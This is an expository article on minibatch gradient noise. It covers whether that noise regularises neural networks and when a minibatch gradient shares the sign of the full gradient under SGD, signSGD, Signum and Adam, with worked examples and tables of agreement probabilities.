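# Whether minibatch gradient noise regularises neural networks, and when minibatch gradients share the sign of the full gradient

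## Minibatch gradients, noise and implicit regularisation

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters step by step until its outputs fit a set of examples. Minibatch gradient noise is the random error that arises because each step computes the gradient from a small random sample of those examples rather than all of them. This noise makes individual steps less accurate, but researchers have suspected for years that it also steers training toward solutions that work better on data outside the training set. That would make it a form of regularisation, which is anything that discourages a model from merely memorising its examples. Theoretical results differ between optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes), and experimental results are mixed.

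### The noise in a minibatch gradient

Write θ for the vector of all parameters and ℓ_i(θ) for the loss on example i, a number that is large when the network gets that example badly wrong. The training loss is the average over the N examples of the training set:

L(θ) = (ℓ_1(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ)) / N

The full-batch gradient g = ∇L(θ) has one component per parameter, and g_j is the rate at which the training loss rises as parameter j increases. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small amount in the direction opposite to the sign of g_j. Computing g takes a pass over all N examples for every step, so in practice the optimiser averages the gradients of b randomly drawn examples. This average is the minibatch gradient ĝ, and the difference ĝ − g is the gradient noise.

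The size of the noise depends on how much gradients differ across examples. The per-sample covariance Σ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients, and its diagonal entry Σ_jj = σ_j² is their variance for parameter j. If the draws are independent, the minibatch gradient has mean g and covariance Σ/b (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*). Component j of the noise therefore has variance Σ_jj/b and standard deviation σ_j/√b.

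Suppose the training set has four examples whose gradients for some parameter are 4, −2, 4 and −2. The full-batch component is g_j = 1. Every example lies 3 away from it, so σ_j = 3 and Σ_jj = 9. A minibatch of one gives either 4 or −2. Averaging nine independent draws reduces the standard deviation to 1, which is still as large as the gradient itself. Each further halving takes four times as many draws, so 36 draws reduce it to 0.5. With 900 draws it is 0.1.

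Training programs usually shuffle the data and deal it out in batches, so that no example comes up twice within one pass, or epoch. This sampling without replacement makes the noise slightly smaller. The exact variance is

(Σ_jj / b) · (N − b) / (N − 1),

which follows from an identity that Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, use for the whole vector. The four examples confirm it. Their six possible pairs have averages 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 and −2, with variance 3, and the formula gives (9/2)·(2/3) = 3, against 4.5 for independent draws. With 50,000 training images and batches of 128 the correction factor is 0.997 and hardly matters. It matters when a batch is a sizeable share of the dataset, and at b = N the noise vanishes. Shuffling also ties the batches of an epoch together: if the parameters stood still for the whole epoch, the noise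 of all its minibatches would sum to zero.

For the whole parameter vector, the expected squared length of the noise is tr Σ/b, where tr Σ is the sum of the variances σ_j². Dividing by the squared length of the full-batch gradient gives the noise ratio

λ = B_simple / b, with B_simple = tr Σ / ‖g‖².

McCandlish and colleagues introduced the simple noise scale, B_simple, which is the batch size at which noise and gradient are equally large. In the four-example case it is 9. They calculated that, with the best step size for each batch size b, the progress of one step is the noiseless maximum divided by 1 + B/b. Here B is a version of the noise scale that weights each direction by the curvature of the loss, and it equals B_simple when the curvature is the same in all directions. Well below B, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. At b = B a step makes half the maximum progress,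 and well above B extra examples add little. They also found that the noise scale grows during training as the loss falls, so a batch that is large relative to the noise scale at the start may be small relative to it by the end.

B_simple is a single number for a vector that may have billions of components, so it can hide large differences in their relative noise. Suppose two parameters both have σ_j = 1, but one has gradient 1 and the other 0.01. B_simple is then about 2, and a batch of 200 looks almost noiseless at λ = 0.01. Yet the noise in each component has a standard deviation of 0.07, seven times the smaller gradient. This matters little for plain gradient descent, because the small component barely affects the step, but it can matter a lot for optimisers that rescale each component separately.

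### From gradient to step

The table gives each optimiser's update to parameter j. The learning rate η sets the overall step length, and all running averages start at zero.

| Optimiser | Running averages | Update |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | θ_j ← θ_j − η ĝ_j |
| SGD with momentum | m_j ← β m_j + ĝ_j | θ_j ← θ_j − η m_j |
| signSGD | none | θ_j ← θ_j − η sign(ĝ_j) |
| Signum | m_j ← β m_j + (1 − β) ĝ_j | θ_j ← θ_j − η sign(m_j) |
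| Adam | m_j ← β1 m_j + (1 − β1) ĝ_j and v_j ← β2 v_j + (1 − β2) ĝ_j² | θ_j ← θ_j − η m̂_j / (√v̂_j + ε) |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent with ĝ in place of g. Its step is proportional to ĝ, so from any given point the average SGD step equals the full-batch step. Momentum uses a weighted sum of the current and earlier minibatch gradients. At β = 0.9 the latest gradient has weight 1, the one before it 0.9, then 0.81 and so on. If the true gradient hardly changes over these steps and the noise is independent from step to step, the sum has the same noise ratio as the gradient of a batch (1 + β)/(1 − β) = 19 times as large.

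Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it moves every parameter by the same amount. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied it in *signSGD* as a way to reduce communication between machines, because a sign takes one bit. They also added Signum, which takes the sign of the running average of the gradients. With signSGD, the average minibatch step no longer equals the full-batch step. If the gradients are 4, −2, 4 and −2 and each batch has one example, signSGD moves up and down equally often, so its average step is zero, whereas SGD's average step on the same batches equals its full-batch step.

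Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) divides a running average of gradients by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The decay rate β1 sets how many steps the first average covers, roughly 1/(1 − β1), and so how slowly the update direction responds to new gradients. β2 does the same for the second average, and so sets how slowly the divisor responds. The defaults, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, average over about ten and a thousand steps respectively. A single very large gradient therefore soon fades from the numerator but keeps shrinking that parameter's steps for much longer. Cattaneo and Shigida note that developers of large language models often lower β2 to about 0.95, which averages over about twenty steps, partly because this can make training more stable.

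Adam's m and v start at zero, so at step t it corrects them by dividing m by 1 − β1ᵗ and v by 1 − β2ᵗ, which gives m̂ and v̂. Without this correction, the ratio in the first update would have magnitude 0.1/√0.001, about 3.2, at the default values of β1 and β2. With it, the ratio is exactly ±1, apart from the effect of the small constant ε that prevents division by zero, so Adam's first step is a sign step of length η. Later, the ratio stays near ±1 for a parameter whose recent gradients are similar and falls toward 0 where they cancel. Bernstein and colleagues point out that setting β1 and β2 to zero turns Adam into signSGD. AdamW, the variant common in language-model training, also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

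### Why a perfect fit does not settle the matter

Low training loss is useful only as a means to low population loss, which is the loss on new data from the same source. Developers estimate population loss on a test set that they keep out of training, because a network could memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). The generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss, and the same definition applies to error rates.

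Modern networks are large enough to memorise their training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image classifier with 1.6 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. With the correct labels and no explicit regularisation, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the same network again reached 100% on the training set but only 9.78% on the test set, which is chance. The network's size and training accuracy were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference in test accuracy.

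Networks that fit the same correctly labelled training data perfectly can differ widely in test accuracy. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD and batches of 128. It reached 84.8% test accuracy from an ordinary random starting point, but only 56.0% when they first trained it to fit randomly labelled copies of the images and then switched to the correct labels. Training accuracy was 100% both times. Both runs had minibatch noise, but it did not bring the second up to the accuracy of the first. Adding data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and a penalty on large weights raised test accuracy from the two starting points to 94.7% and 94.2%. Adding momentum alone also closed almost the whole gap. The poor starting point is artificial, and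 ordinary random starts rarely end so badly, but the experiment counts against the idea that noise reliably finds good solutions by itself.

When many parameter settings fit equally well, something must determine which one training finds. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that the learning algorithm favours some of the fitting models over others. This preference is called implicit regularisation when it comes from the optimiser and not from a penalty in the loss.

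The simplest case is a linear model with two weights and one training example, the input (1, 2) with target 5. Any weights with w_1 + 2w_2 = 5 fit perfectly. Every gradient is a multiple of the input, so gradient descent from zero moves in that direction and stops at w = (1, 2), the fitting solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm (ordinary length). Sign descent from zero moves both weights equally and arrives at (5/3, 5/3), the fitting solution whose largest weight is smallest. For a new input (1, 0), the two models predict 1 and 1.67, while another perfect fit, (5, 0), predicts 5. More generally, Zhang and colleagues show that in a linear model with at least as many weights as examples, SGD from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution if it fits the data perfectly.

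In the toy case, different optimisers reach different models from the same data and loss, so the choice of optimiser matters. Implicit regularisation also does not need noise, because with a single example the minibatch gradient equals the full-batch gradient. Anyone who credits minibatch noise with good generalisation therefore has to show an effect beyond that of the same optimiser without noise.

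The favoured solution may not be a good one. Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing a set of handwritten digits raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390 while halving its test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that calling a low-norm model "simple" makes the preference for it sound methodologically justified, but they know of no theorem connecting such properties of individual models to good generalisation.

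### Sharpness

Much of the theory about noise concerns another property of solutions, sharpness: how much the loss can rise when the parameters move slightly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, built a training method around the worst case,

max L(θ + δ) − L(θ), over all perturbations δ of size at most ρ.

ℓ2 sharpness limits the length ‖δ‖ of the combined change to all parameters, so moving one parameter further leaves less room for the others to move. ℓ∞ sharpness lets every parameter move by up to ρ at once. Researchers disagree about how well either measure predicts performance on new data.

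For small ρ both have simple approximations. To first order, L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ g·δ, the sum of the products g_j δ_j. With an ℓ2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this sum by ‖g‖‖δ‖, hence by ρ‖g‖, and the perturbation δ = ρg/‖g‖ attains the bound. With an ℓ∞ budget each product is at most ρ|g_j|, and choosing δ_j = ρ sign(g_j) attains every one of these limits together. So

ℓ2 sharpness ≈ ρ‖g‖ and ℓ∞ sharpness ≈ ρ‖g‖₁,

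where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values |g_j|. For g = (3, −4) these are 5ρ and 7ρ. In high dimension they can be much further apart: with a million components of equal size, ‖g‖₁ is a thousand times ‖g‖.

The worst ℓ∞ perturbation is the sign vector, which full-batch sign descent also subtracts. This gives some reason to expect ‖g‖₁ in the theory of sign-based optimisers and ‖g‖ in that of SGD. Both approximations are zero at an exact minimum, where g is zero, even if the loss rises sharply around it, because the rise there comes from curvature, a second-order effect. They are therefore more informative about the path of training than about its end point.

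### What the noise might do

Minibatch noise might help regularise neural networks. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) argues that SGD with a small but finite learning rate follows, on average, the path of steepest descent on a modified loss, which adds small correction terms to the original. One correction penalises large full-batch gradients and would be present even without noise. Another penalises points where the minibatch gradients differ a lot from the full gradient.

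Noise might instead matter only because reducing it takes more computation per step. McCandlish and colleagues treat it this way: larger batches make each step more accurate but require more computation, so choosing a batch size means trading computation against time.

The effect of minibatch noise may also depend on the optimiser. In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models with batches ranging from small ones to the entire dataset. Removing the noise did little for the training loss that SGD reached in a given number of steps. Adam improved, and sign descent, the worst method at small batches, became competitive with Adam at full batch. These results concern training loss and leave generalisation open. For Adam with β1 at 0.9, Cattaneo and Shigida predict that raising β2 should push training toward flatter regions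 when the batch size b is well below 2·B_simple and toward sharper ones when b is well above it.

Finally, the benefit of noise may depend on whether training repeats the data. In multi-epoch training the network sees each example many times and can memorise it, which creates a generalisation gap that noise could reduce. In one-pass training, which is common for large language models, every minibatch is new to the network, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss. The gap between training and test performance then largely disappears. Cattaneo and Shigida argue that sharpness may still be worth controlling in that setting. They cite findings that link sharpness to how much a model degrades when developers store its weights at lower precision and how much it forgets in later training.

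## When a minibatch gradient has the sign of the full gradient

signSGD moves every parameter by the same amount, so a single minibatch can only move a parameter the right way or the wrong way. It moves parameter j the right way when ĝ_j has the same sign as g_j. This event is sign agreement, and its probability depends mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio

r_j = √b · |g_j| / σ_j,

which is the size of the full-batch component in standard deviations of its minibatch noise. In the four-example case above, with g_j = 1 and σ_j = 3, nine independent draws give r_j = 1 and 36 draws give r_j = 2. A component with r_j well above 1 is gradient-dominated, and one with r_j well below 1 is noise-dominated. (Some papers also use "noise-dominated" for a range of learning rates, which is a different idea.)

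### Gaussian noise

A minibatch gradient is an average over b examples, so by the central limit theorem its noise should be close to normal when b is large enough. Suppose it is exactly normal and g_j is positive. Then

ĝ_j = g_j + (σ_j/√b) · Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable. This is positive exactly when Z > −√b·g_j/σ_j, that is, when Z > −r_j. The normal distribution is symmetric, so

P(agreement) = Φ(r_j),

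where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A negative g_j gives the same result by the mirror-image argument. Balles and Hennig (2018), in *Dissecting Adam*, state the same formula in terms of the error function. The table sets it beside two lower bounds that hold under weaker assumptions.

| r_j | Gaussian noise | Any symmetric, single-peaked noise | Any noise at all |
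|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | at least 53% | at least 1% |
| 0.5 | 69% | at least 64% | at least 20% |
| 1 | 84% | at least 79% | at least 50% |
| 2 | 98% | at least 94% | at least 80% |
| 3 | 99.9% | at least 97.5% | at least 90% |

For small r_j, the Gaussian formula is approximately linear, Φ(r_j) ≈ 0.5 + 0.4·r_j. Since r_j grows with the square root of the batch size, the probability that the signs match rises slowly when noise dominates. Raising it from 54% to 58% takes four times as many examples, and raising it from 54% to 84% takes a hundred times as many.

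### Bounds without the Gaussian assumption

Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote Is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, assume only that the noise in each component is symmetric about zero and has a single peak. The original signSGD paper by Bernstein and colleagues contains the proof. The sign is wrong only if the noise points against g_j and is at least as large as |g_j|. By symmetry, the probability of this is half the probability that the noise exceeds |g_j| in either direction. An inequality that Gauss published in 1823 limits that probability for any single-peaked distribution, and halving it gives

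P(disagreement) ≤ 2/(9·r_j²) if r_j > 2/√3, and

P(disagreement) ≤ 1/2 − r_j/(2√3) otherwise.

At r_j = 1 the bound allows disagreement in up to 21% of minibatches, compared with 16% for Gaussian noise. At r_j = 2 it allows up to 5.6%, compared with 2.3%. No tighter bound is possible at r_j = 1 without further assumptions, because uniform noise attains this one. The bound also stays below one half however small r_j is, so under these assumptions even a very noisy minibatch gradient has the sign of the full gradient more often than not. *Enhancing SignSGD* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reduces the bound to a simpler and weaker form, in which the probability of agreement is at least 1/2 + min(1, r_j)/6, and uses it to analyse signSGD with a small, fixed batch size.

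If the shape of the noise is unknown, the guarantee is much weaker. Bernstein and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, to show that the probability of the signs disagreeing is at most 1/(1 + r_j²), which is below 1/2 only when r_j is above 1.

### Skewed noise

The probability of agreement exceeds one half when the median of ĝ_j has the same sign as its mean. The median and mean coincide for symmetric noise, but they can lie on opposite sides of zero for skewed noise.

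Suppose the gradient of a single example for some parameter is −1 with probability 0.9 and +10 with probability 0.1. The full-batch component is −0.9 + 1 = +0.1, and σ_j = 3.3. A single example has the right sign only 10% of the time. For a batch of b examples, the average is positive when more than b/11 of them are +10. A batch of 10 needs one such example and a batch of 12 needs two, so the probability of agreement rises and falls as b grows.

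| Batch size b | r_j | Actual agreement | Φ(r_j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 65% | 54% |
| 12 | 0.10 | 34% | 54% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 61% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 55% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 84% | 83% |

Skew can also make a minibatch gradient more likely to have the right sign. If the example gradients were +1 with probability 0.9 and −8 with probability 0.1, the mean would again be +0.1, but a single example's gradient would have the right sign 90% of the time.

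Ordinary classifiers produce noise of this kind. In the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the output bias of a class is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the example belongs to it. Suppose a class makes up 1% of the data and the network always assigns it a probability of 0.5%. An example from the class contributes −0.995 and any other example contributes +0.005, so the full gradient is −0.005 and full-batch gradient descent would raise the bias. But a batch of 32 contains no example of the class 72% of the time, and its gradient is then positive. The minibatch gradient therefore has the correct sign only 28% of the time, compared with the 61% given by the Gaussian formula.

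Averaging enough gradients before taking the sign fixes the problem, but voting on signs does not. In majority voting, each machine sends the signs of its own minibatch gradient, and a central server uses the more common sign for each parameter. If 21 machines each use one example from the −1/+10 distribution, the average of their gradients has the right sign 64% of the time, but the majority vote is right only about once in a million. Bernstein and colleagues give a similar example, with values of +50 and −1, to explain why their analysis needs symmetric noise.

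Safaryan and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods*, drop the assumption about the shape of the noise and require only that ĝ_j has the same sign as g_j with probability above one half whenever g_j ≠ 0. Under this success-probability assumption, they prove that signSGD converges even if the gradient estimate is biased. Symmetric, single-peaked noise satisfies the assumption, as does any noise with finite variance if the batch size exceeds 2σ_j²/g_j², or equivalently if r_j > √2.

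They also give a condition that uses the third moment of the noise, which grows with rare, large deviations, and this condition often requires far fewer examples. For the −1/+10 distribution, the variance condition requires more than 2,178 examples and the third-moment condition about 180. For the +50/−1 distribution, whose mean of 4.1 is larger relative to its noise, about 20 are enough. This fits the remark by Bernstein and colleagues that averages of a few tens of samples from that distribution already start to look Gaussian. The number of examples needed for the central limit theorem to make the sign reliable therefore depends on the size of the mean as well as on the skew.

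Safaryan and Richtárik use an example from earlier work to show how training can fail when the assumption doesn't hold. The problem has two parameters, two training examples and a minimum at (0, 0). At the point (1, 1), with the problem's one free constant set to 0.1, the gradients for the two training examples are (0.44, −0.36) and (−0.36, 0.44). Their average is (0.04, 0.04), so both parameters should decrease. But with one training example per batch, signSGD always raises one parameter and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum stays at 2 whatever the learning rate, and training never reaches the minimum.

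### From single components to the whole gradient

The simple noise scale, B_simple, describes the whole vector, and its relation to the signs of components is easiest to see from a noise scale for each component. Let B_j = σ_j²/g_j², the batch size at which r_j = 1. Then r_j = √(b/B_j), and the definition of B_simple can be rewritten as

B_simple = Σ_j w_j B_j, with weights w_j = g_j²/‖g‖².

B_simple is thus an average of the components' noise scales, with most of the weight on components with large gradients. If all components are alike, every B_j equals B_simple and the noise ratio λ determines sign agreement, because r_j = 1/√λ. Agreement is then 84% at b = B_simple, 92% at b = 2·B_simple, and 54% at b = B_simple/100.

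When components have different noise scales, λ can be small even though some signs are nearly random. In the earlier example of two parameters with σ_j = 1 and gradients 1 and 0.01, the component noise scales are 1 and 10,000, but the second has a weight of only 0.0001, so B_simple is only about 2. At b = 100, λ is 0.02 and the first component practically always has the right sign. With r_j = 0.1, the second has the right sign only 54% of the time, and reaching 84% would take a batch of 10,000.

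Conversely, most components can have the right sign even when λ is large. Bernstein and colleagues constructed a toy problem in which the loss is half the squared length of a vector of 100 parameters, and noise with a standard deviation of 100 affects only the first parameter's gradient. From a typical starting point, B_simple is about 100, so λ is also about 100 at a batch size of one, but the other 99 components have no noise and always have the right sign. In *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, Tao, Yu and Zhang (2026) give each component its own noise variance, because a single total cannot distinguish noise in a few components from noise in all of them. They measure progress by ‖g‖₁ and prove that, when only a few components are noisy, signSGD can need fewer gradient evaluations than SGD by a factor as large as the number of parameters. SignSGD also converged faster than SGD when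 they pretrained nanoGPT and LLaMA language models.

### Momentum as a larger batch

At β = 0.9, the running average whose sign Signum takes has the same 19-fold advantage as the momentum described earlier. The factor comes from the weights. A gradient from k steps ago has weight (1 − β)·βᵏ, and these weights sum to 1. If g_j stays the same and the noise is independent from step to step, the average therefore has mean g_j, and its variance is that of one minibatch multiplied by the sum of the squared weights:

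(1 − β)² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β)/(1 + β).

At β = 0.9 this is 0.1/1.9, or 1/19. A batch of 32 then has the noise of a batch of 608, and r_j rises by a factor of √19 ≈ 4.4. Sign agreement rises from 54% to 67% for a component that starts at r_j = 0.1, and from 69% to 98.5% for one that starts at 0.5. β1 has the same effect in Adam. As Balles and Hennig point out, Adam divides the running average by a positive number, which leaves its sign unchanged, so that sign sets the direction of each parameter's step.

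The gain from a running average depends on the gradient changing slowly. Suppose g_j falls at a constant rate and passes through zero. A running average with β = 0.9 lags β/(1 − β) = 9 steps behind, so its expected value keeps the old sign for nine steps after the crossing, however large the batch. Bernstein and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. In their convergence bound for Signum, the noise term shrinks in proportion to √(1 − β), while the term for outdated gradients grows as 1/(1 − β). Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore reduces the noise term about threefold and increases the other tenfold.

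The independence condition usually matters less. When batches are shuffled, their noise is slightly negatively correlated within an epoch, so their average is a little more accurate than the formula predicts. The difference is small when the average covers ten or twenty of the 390 batches in an epoch.

### Estimating the signal without bias

Measuring r_j in a real network requires computing g_j, which takes a full pass over the training set. Bernstein and colleagues did this for a small image network, adding one pass per epoch to compute the exact mean and standard deviation of every gradient component. A full pass is impractical for the large text collections used to train language models, so researchers estimate g from M minibatches with the parameters held fixed.

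The obvious method is to average the M minibatch gradients and treat the result as g. This makes the signal look too strong, because the average contains leftover noise and squaring turns that noise into apparent signal:

E[(average of M minibatches)_j²] = g_j² + σ_j²/(b·M).

Dividing by the noise variance σ_j²/b shows that the naive estimate of r_j² is too large by 1/M. With M = 256, a component whose true gradient is zero will typically appear to have r_j ≈ 0.06. The whole vector has the same bias. If the squared length of the true gradient is one thousandth of the noise variance, the naive estimate of that ratio from 256 minibatches is about 0.0049, almost five times too large. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) corrects for this with an unbiased estimator.

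The correction comes from McCandlish and colleagues, who obtained the noise scale with little extra computation in training that spreads each batch over several machines. The expected squared length of a minibatch gradient is ‖g‖² + tr Σ/b, so measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations with two unknowns. If the squared length averages 11 for batches of 100 and 2 for batches of 1,000, then tr Σ = 1,000, ‖g‖² = 1 and B_simple = 1,000. They compared the gradients on each machine with the gradient averaged over all machines, and smoothed both quantities over time before dividing because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is biased.

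Subtracting the bias works well for sums over many components, but it cannot recover the sign of a single weak component. If r_j = 0.01 for one minibatch, the average of 256 minibatches has r_j = 0.16. The sign of that average is right only 56% of the time, so it is a poor reference for checking other minibatches.

Comparing minibatch gradients with the exact full-batch gradient has a different complication, because each minibatch is part of the training set. Even if the example gradients for every component were Gaussian noise around zero, their training-set average would differ from zero by chance, and each minibatch would have contributed to that average. If the training set divides into M minibatches and components are weighted by |g_j|, the sign agreement would be about 1/2 + 1/(2√M), or 57% for M = 51. This agreement with the full-batch gradient is real, but it is not evidence about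 the gradient on new data.

### Measurements in real networks

Early measurements largely supported the assumption of symmetric, single-peaked noise. Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet with batches of 256, using SGD, Signum and Adam, and plotted the gradient noise for randomly chosen parameters at epoch 50. All the histograms had one peak and were roughly symmetric, and those for ImageNet looked Gaussian. However, a few randomly chosen parameters are unlikely to include the output weights of a rare class, where skew is most likely.

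The same paper measured how evenly the gradient and the noise are spread over the components of ResNet-20. Its measure, ‖v‖₁²/(d·‖v‖²) for a vector v with d components, is 1 when all components have equal size and 1/d when only one is nonzero. Both gradient and noise were widely spread throughout training, to a similar degree. So, unlike in the toy problem, a few extremely noisy parameters did not account for most of the noise. B_simple would be a fair summary if the noisiest components also had the largest gradients, but similar spread does not establish this.

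The most direct early measurements of r_j are in the majority-vote paper. Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and computed r_j for every parameter at the start of each epoch. By about epoch 40, r_j had fallen below 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 for every component, and it stayed there for the rest of training. With Gaussian noise, even the component with the largest r_j would then have had the right sign in at most 88% of minibatches. This agrees with McCandlish and colleagues' finding that the noise scale grows as the loss falls. They also found that their measurements were consistent across batch sizes but not across learning rates, so the noise scale depends on the training path as well as on the network and the data.

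Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, measured sign agreement directly. They studied fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on one dataset is trained further on another, and compared minibatch signs with full-batch signs on a sample of parameters. They weighted each parameter by |g_j|, so that an error on a large component counts for more. Their theory uses the same weighting and assumes that the weighted probability of disagreement is below one half. This assumption is looser than Safaryan and Richtárik's because it allows individual components to have the wrong sign most of the time. The table shows their results for a language model, RoBERTa, on two text-classification tasks and for ResNet18 on two image sets. The last column gives the Gaussian overlap figure 1/2 + 1/(2√M).

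| Model and task | Training examples | Batch size | Weighted agreement | Overlap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, CB | 225 | 8 | 85.5% | 59% |
| RoBERTa, RTE | 2,241 | 8 | 57.1% | 53% |
| ResNet18, Aircraft | 5,334 | 32 | 56.1% | 54% |
| ResNet18, Flowers102 | 1,632 | 32 | 54.3% | 57% |

For a vision transformer, ViT, average sign agreement was only 51.6% on Aircraft and 52.4% on Flowers102. If all gradient components were alike and the noise were Gaussian, 51.6% would correspond to r_j ≈ 0.04. Average agreement was above one half in all six settings, as the theory requires, but only RoBERTa on CB was far above it. For ResNet18 on Flowers102, agreement was lower than overlap alone would produce with Gaussian noise. Skew is a likely reason, since the dataset has 102 classes and a batch of 32 leaves out most of them.

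Disagreement also varied widely between minibatches. For RoBERTa on RTE, the average weighted disagreement was 43%, but in the worst tenth of minibatches it was 87% or more. If the errors were independent and spread over many components, the figure would be about the same in every minibatch. Either a few large components dominated the weighted figure or, more probably, many components tended to have the wrong sign in the same minibatches.

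For larger language models and newer training methods, researchers more often report a single signal-to-noise ratio for the whole gradient vector. *Drowning in Routine* (2026), a study of agents trained by reinforcement learning, defines a ratio for each parameter in its theory but pools all parameters into one ratio to summarise its experiments. Teoh also used a whole-vector ratio, the squared length of the mean gradient divided by the total noise variance, for language models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. These models learned to predict several tokens (words or parts of words) ahead as well as the next one. Teoh split the gradient for the extra predictions into two parts. One moves them toward the model's own next-token prediction, and the other reflects the difference between that prediction and the token that follows in the text.

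The part that depends on the actual token had a ratio 4.1 times lower than the other part in the smallest model and 4.6 times lower in the largest. Because the ratio uses squares, the difference would be roughly a factor of two in r_j if all components were alike. Teoh's explanation is that the signal in this part is the model's prediction error, which shrinks as models get larger or train for longer. The noise comes from seeing only one of the many tokens that could have followed, and training does not remove it.

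## How noise changes sign-based and Adam updates

Gradient noise leaves the average SGD step unchanged but shortens the average signSGD step, because steps in the wrong direction cancel steps in the right one. If a minibatch gives the right sign for parameter j with probability p, the parameter moves the right way on a share p of the steps and the wrong way on the rest, always by η. Its average step is therefore η(2p − 1) in the right direction. With Gaussian noise p is Φ(r_j), so

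average signSGD step = −η · (2Φ(r_j) − 1) · sign(g_j).

### Two limits of the average sign step

When r_j is large, 2Φ(r_j) − 1 is close to 1 and signSGD behaves like full-batch sign descent. When r_j is small, the factor is close to √(2/π)·r_j, or about 0.8·r_j, which gives

average signSGD step ≈ −0.8 · η · √b · g_j/σ_j.

When minibatch noise is much larger than the gradient, signSGD behaves on average like gradient descent with each component divided by its noise level. SignSGD discards the size of the gradient at every step, but if two components have the same noise level, one with twice the gradient still moves about twice as far over many steps because its sign is right more often.

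| r_j | signSGD, 2Φ(r_j) − 1 | Small-r_j formula, 0.8·r_j | Adam without momentum, r_j/√(1 + r_j²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 2.39 | 0.95 |

The small-r_j formula is accurate to within 5% up to about r_j = 0.5, and signSGD is within 5% of sign descent from about r_j = 2. The batch size helps determine r_j. For the earlier pair of parameters with σ_j = 1 and gradients 1 and 0.01, the first moves about 86 times as far as the second on average with one example per batch, close to the ratio of 100 under gradient descent. With 10,000 examples, the ratio is about 1.5. The small-r_j and large-r_j limits can lead to different solutions, as in the earlier two-weight example.

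Quadrupling b at the same learning rate doubles the average signSGD step of a noise-dominated component but leaves the average SGD step unchanged. The signSGD step has a standard deviation of at most η, however noisy the gradient is. For SGD the standard deviation is ησ_j/√b, which grows in proportion to σ_j.

### The same calculation for Adam

Set β1 to 0 and β2 close to 1. Adam's running average of squared gradients then settles near the mean of ĝ_j², which is g_j² + σ_j²/b, and the average update is

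−η · g_j/√(g_j² + σ_j²/b) = −η · sign(g_j) · r_j/√(1 + r_j²).

The last column of the table shows this factor, which never differs from the signSGD factor by more than 0.07. For small r_j it is about 25% larger, a constant ratio that a change in learning rate can offset.

Balles and Hennig give a reason to shrink steps in this way. Suppose we multiply the minibatch sign by a factor γ to match sign(g_j) as closely as possible. If the minibatch sign is correct with probability p, the expected squared error is p(1 − γ)² + (1 − p)(1 + γ)², which is smallest at γ = 2p − 1. The best factor is therefore 1 when the minibatch sign is always correct and 0 when it is correct half the time. Under Gaussian noise, Adam's factor closely approximates 2p − 1.

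When the gradient changes slowly, momentum increases Signum's average step but not Adam's. Adam's denominator includes the noise of single minibatches whatever β1 is, so momentum removes most of the fluctuation from Adam's steps but leaves their average at r_j/√(1 + r_j²). Signum's average step grows because Signum takes the sign after averaging the gradients. At r_j = 0.1 and β1 = 0.9, Adam's average step is 0.10η and Signum's is 0.34η.

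The approximation for Adam fails if the gradient changes within the period that β2 covers. Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026), in *ZEMA*, point out that the denominator then includes the variation of the full gradient from step to step, which a larger batch does not remove. Full-batch Adam is therefore not the same as full-batch sign descent. For example, if g_j was 1 for the past thousand steps and has now settled at 0.1, Adam with default settings moves the parameter by only about 0.1η even without noise, while sign descent moves it by η.

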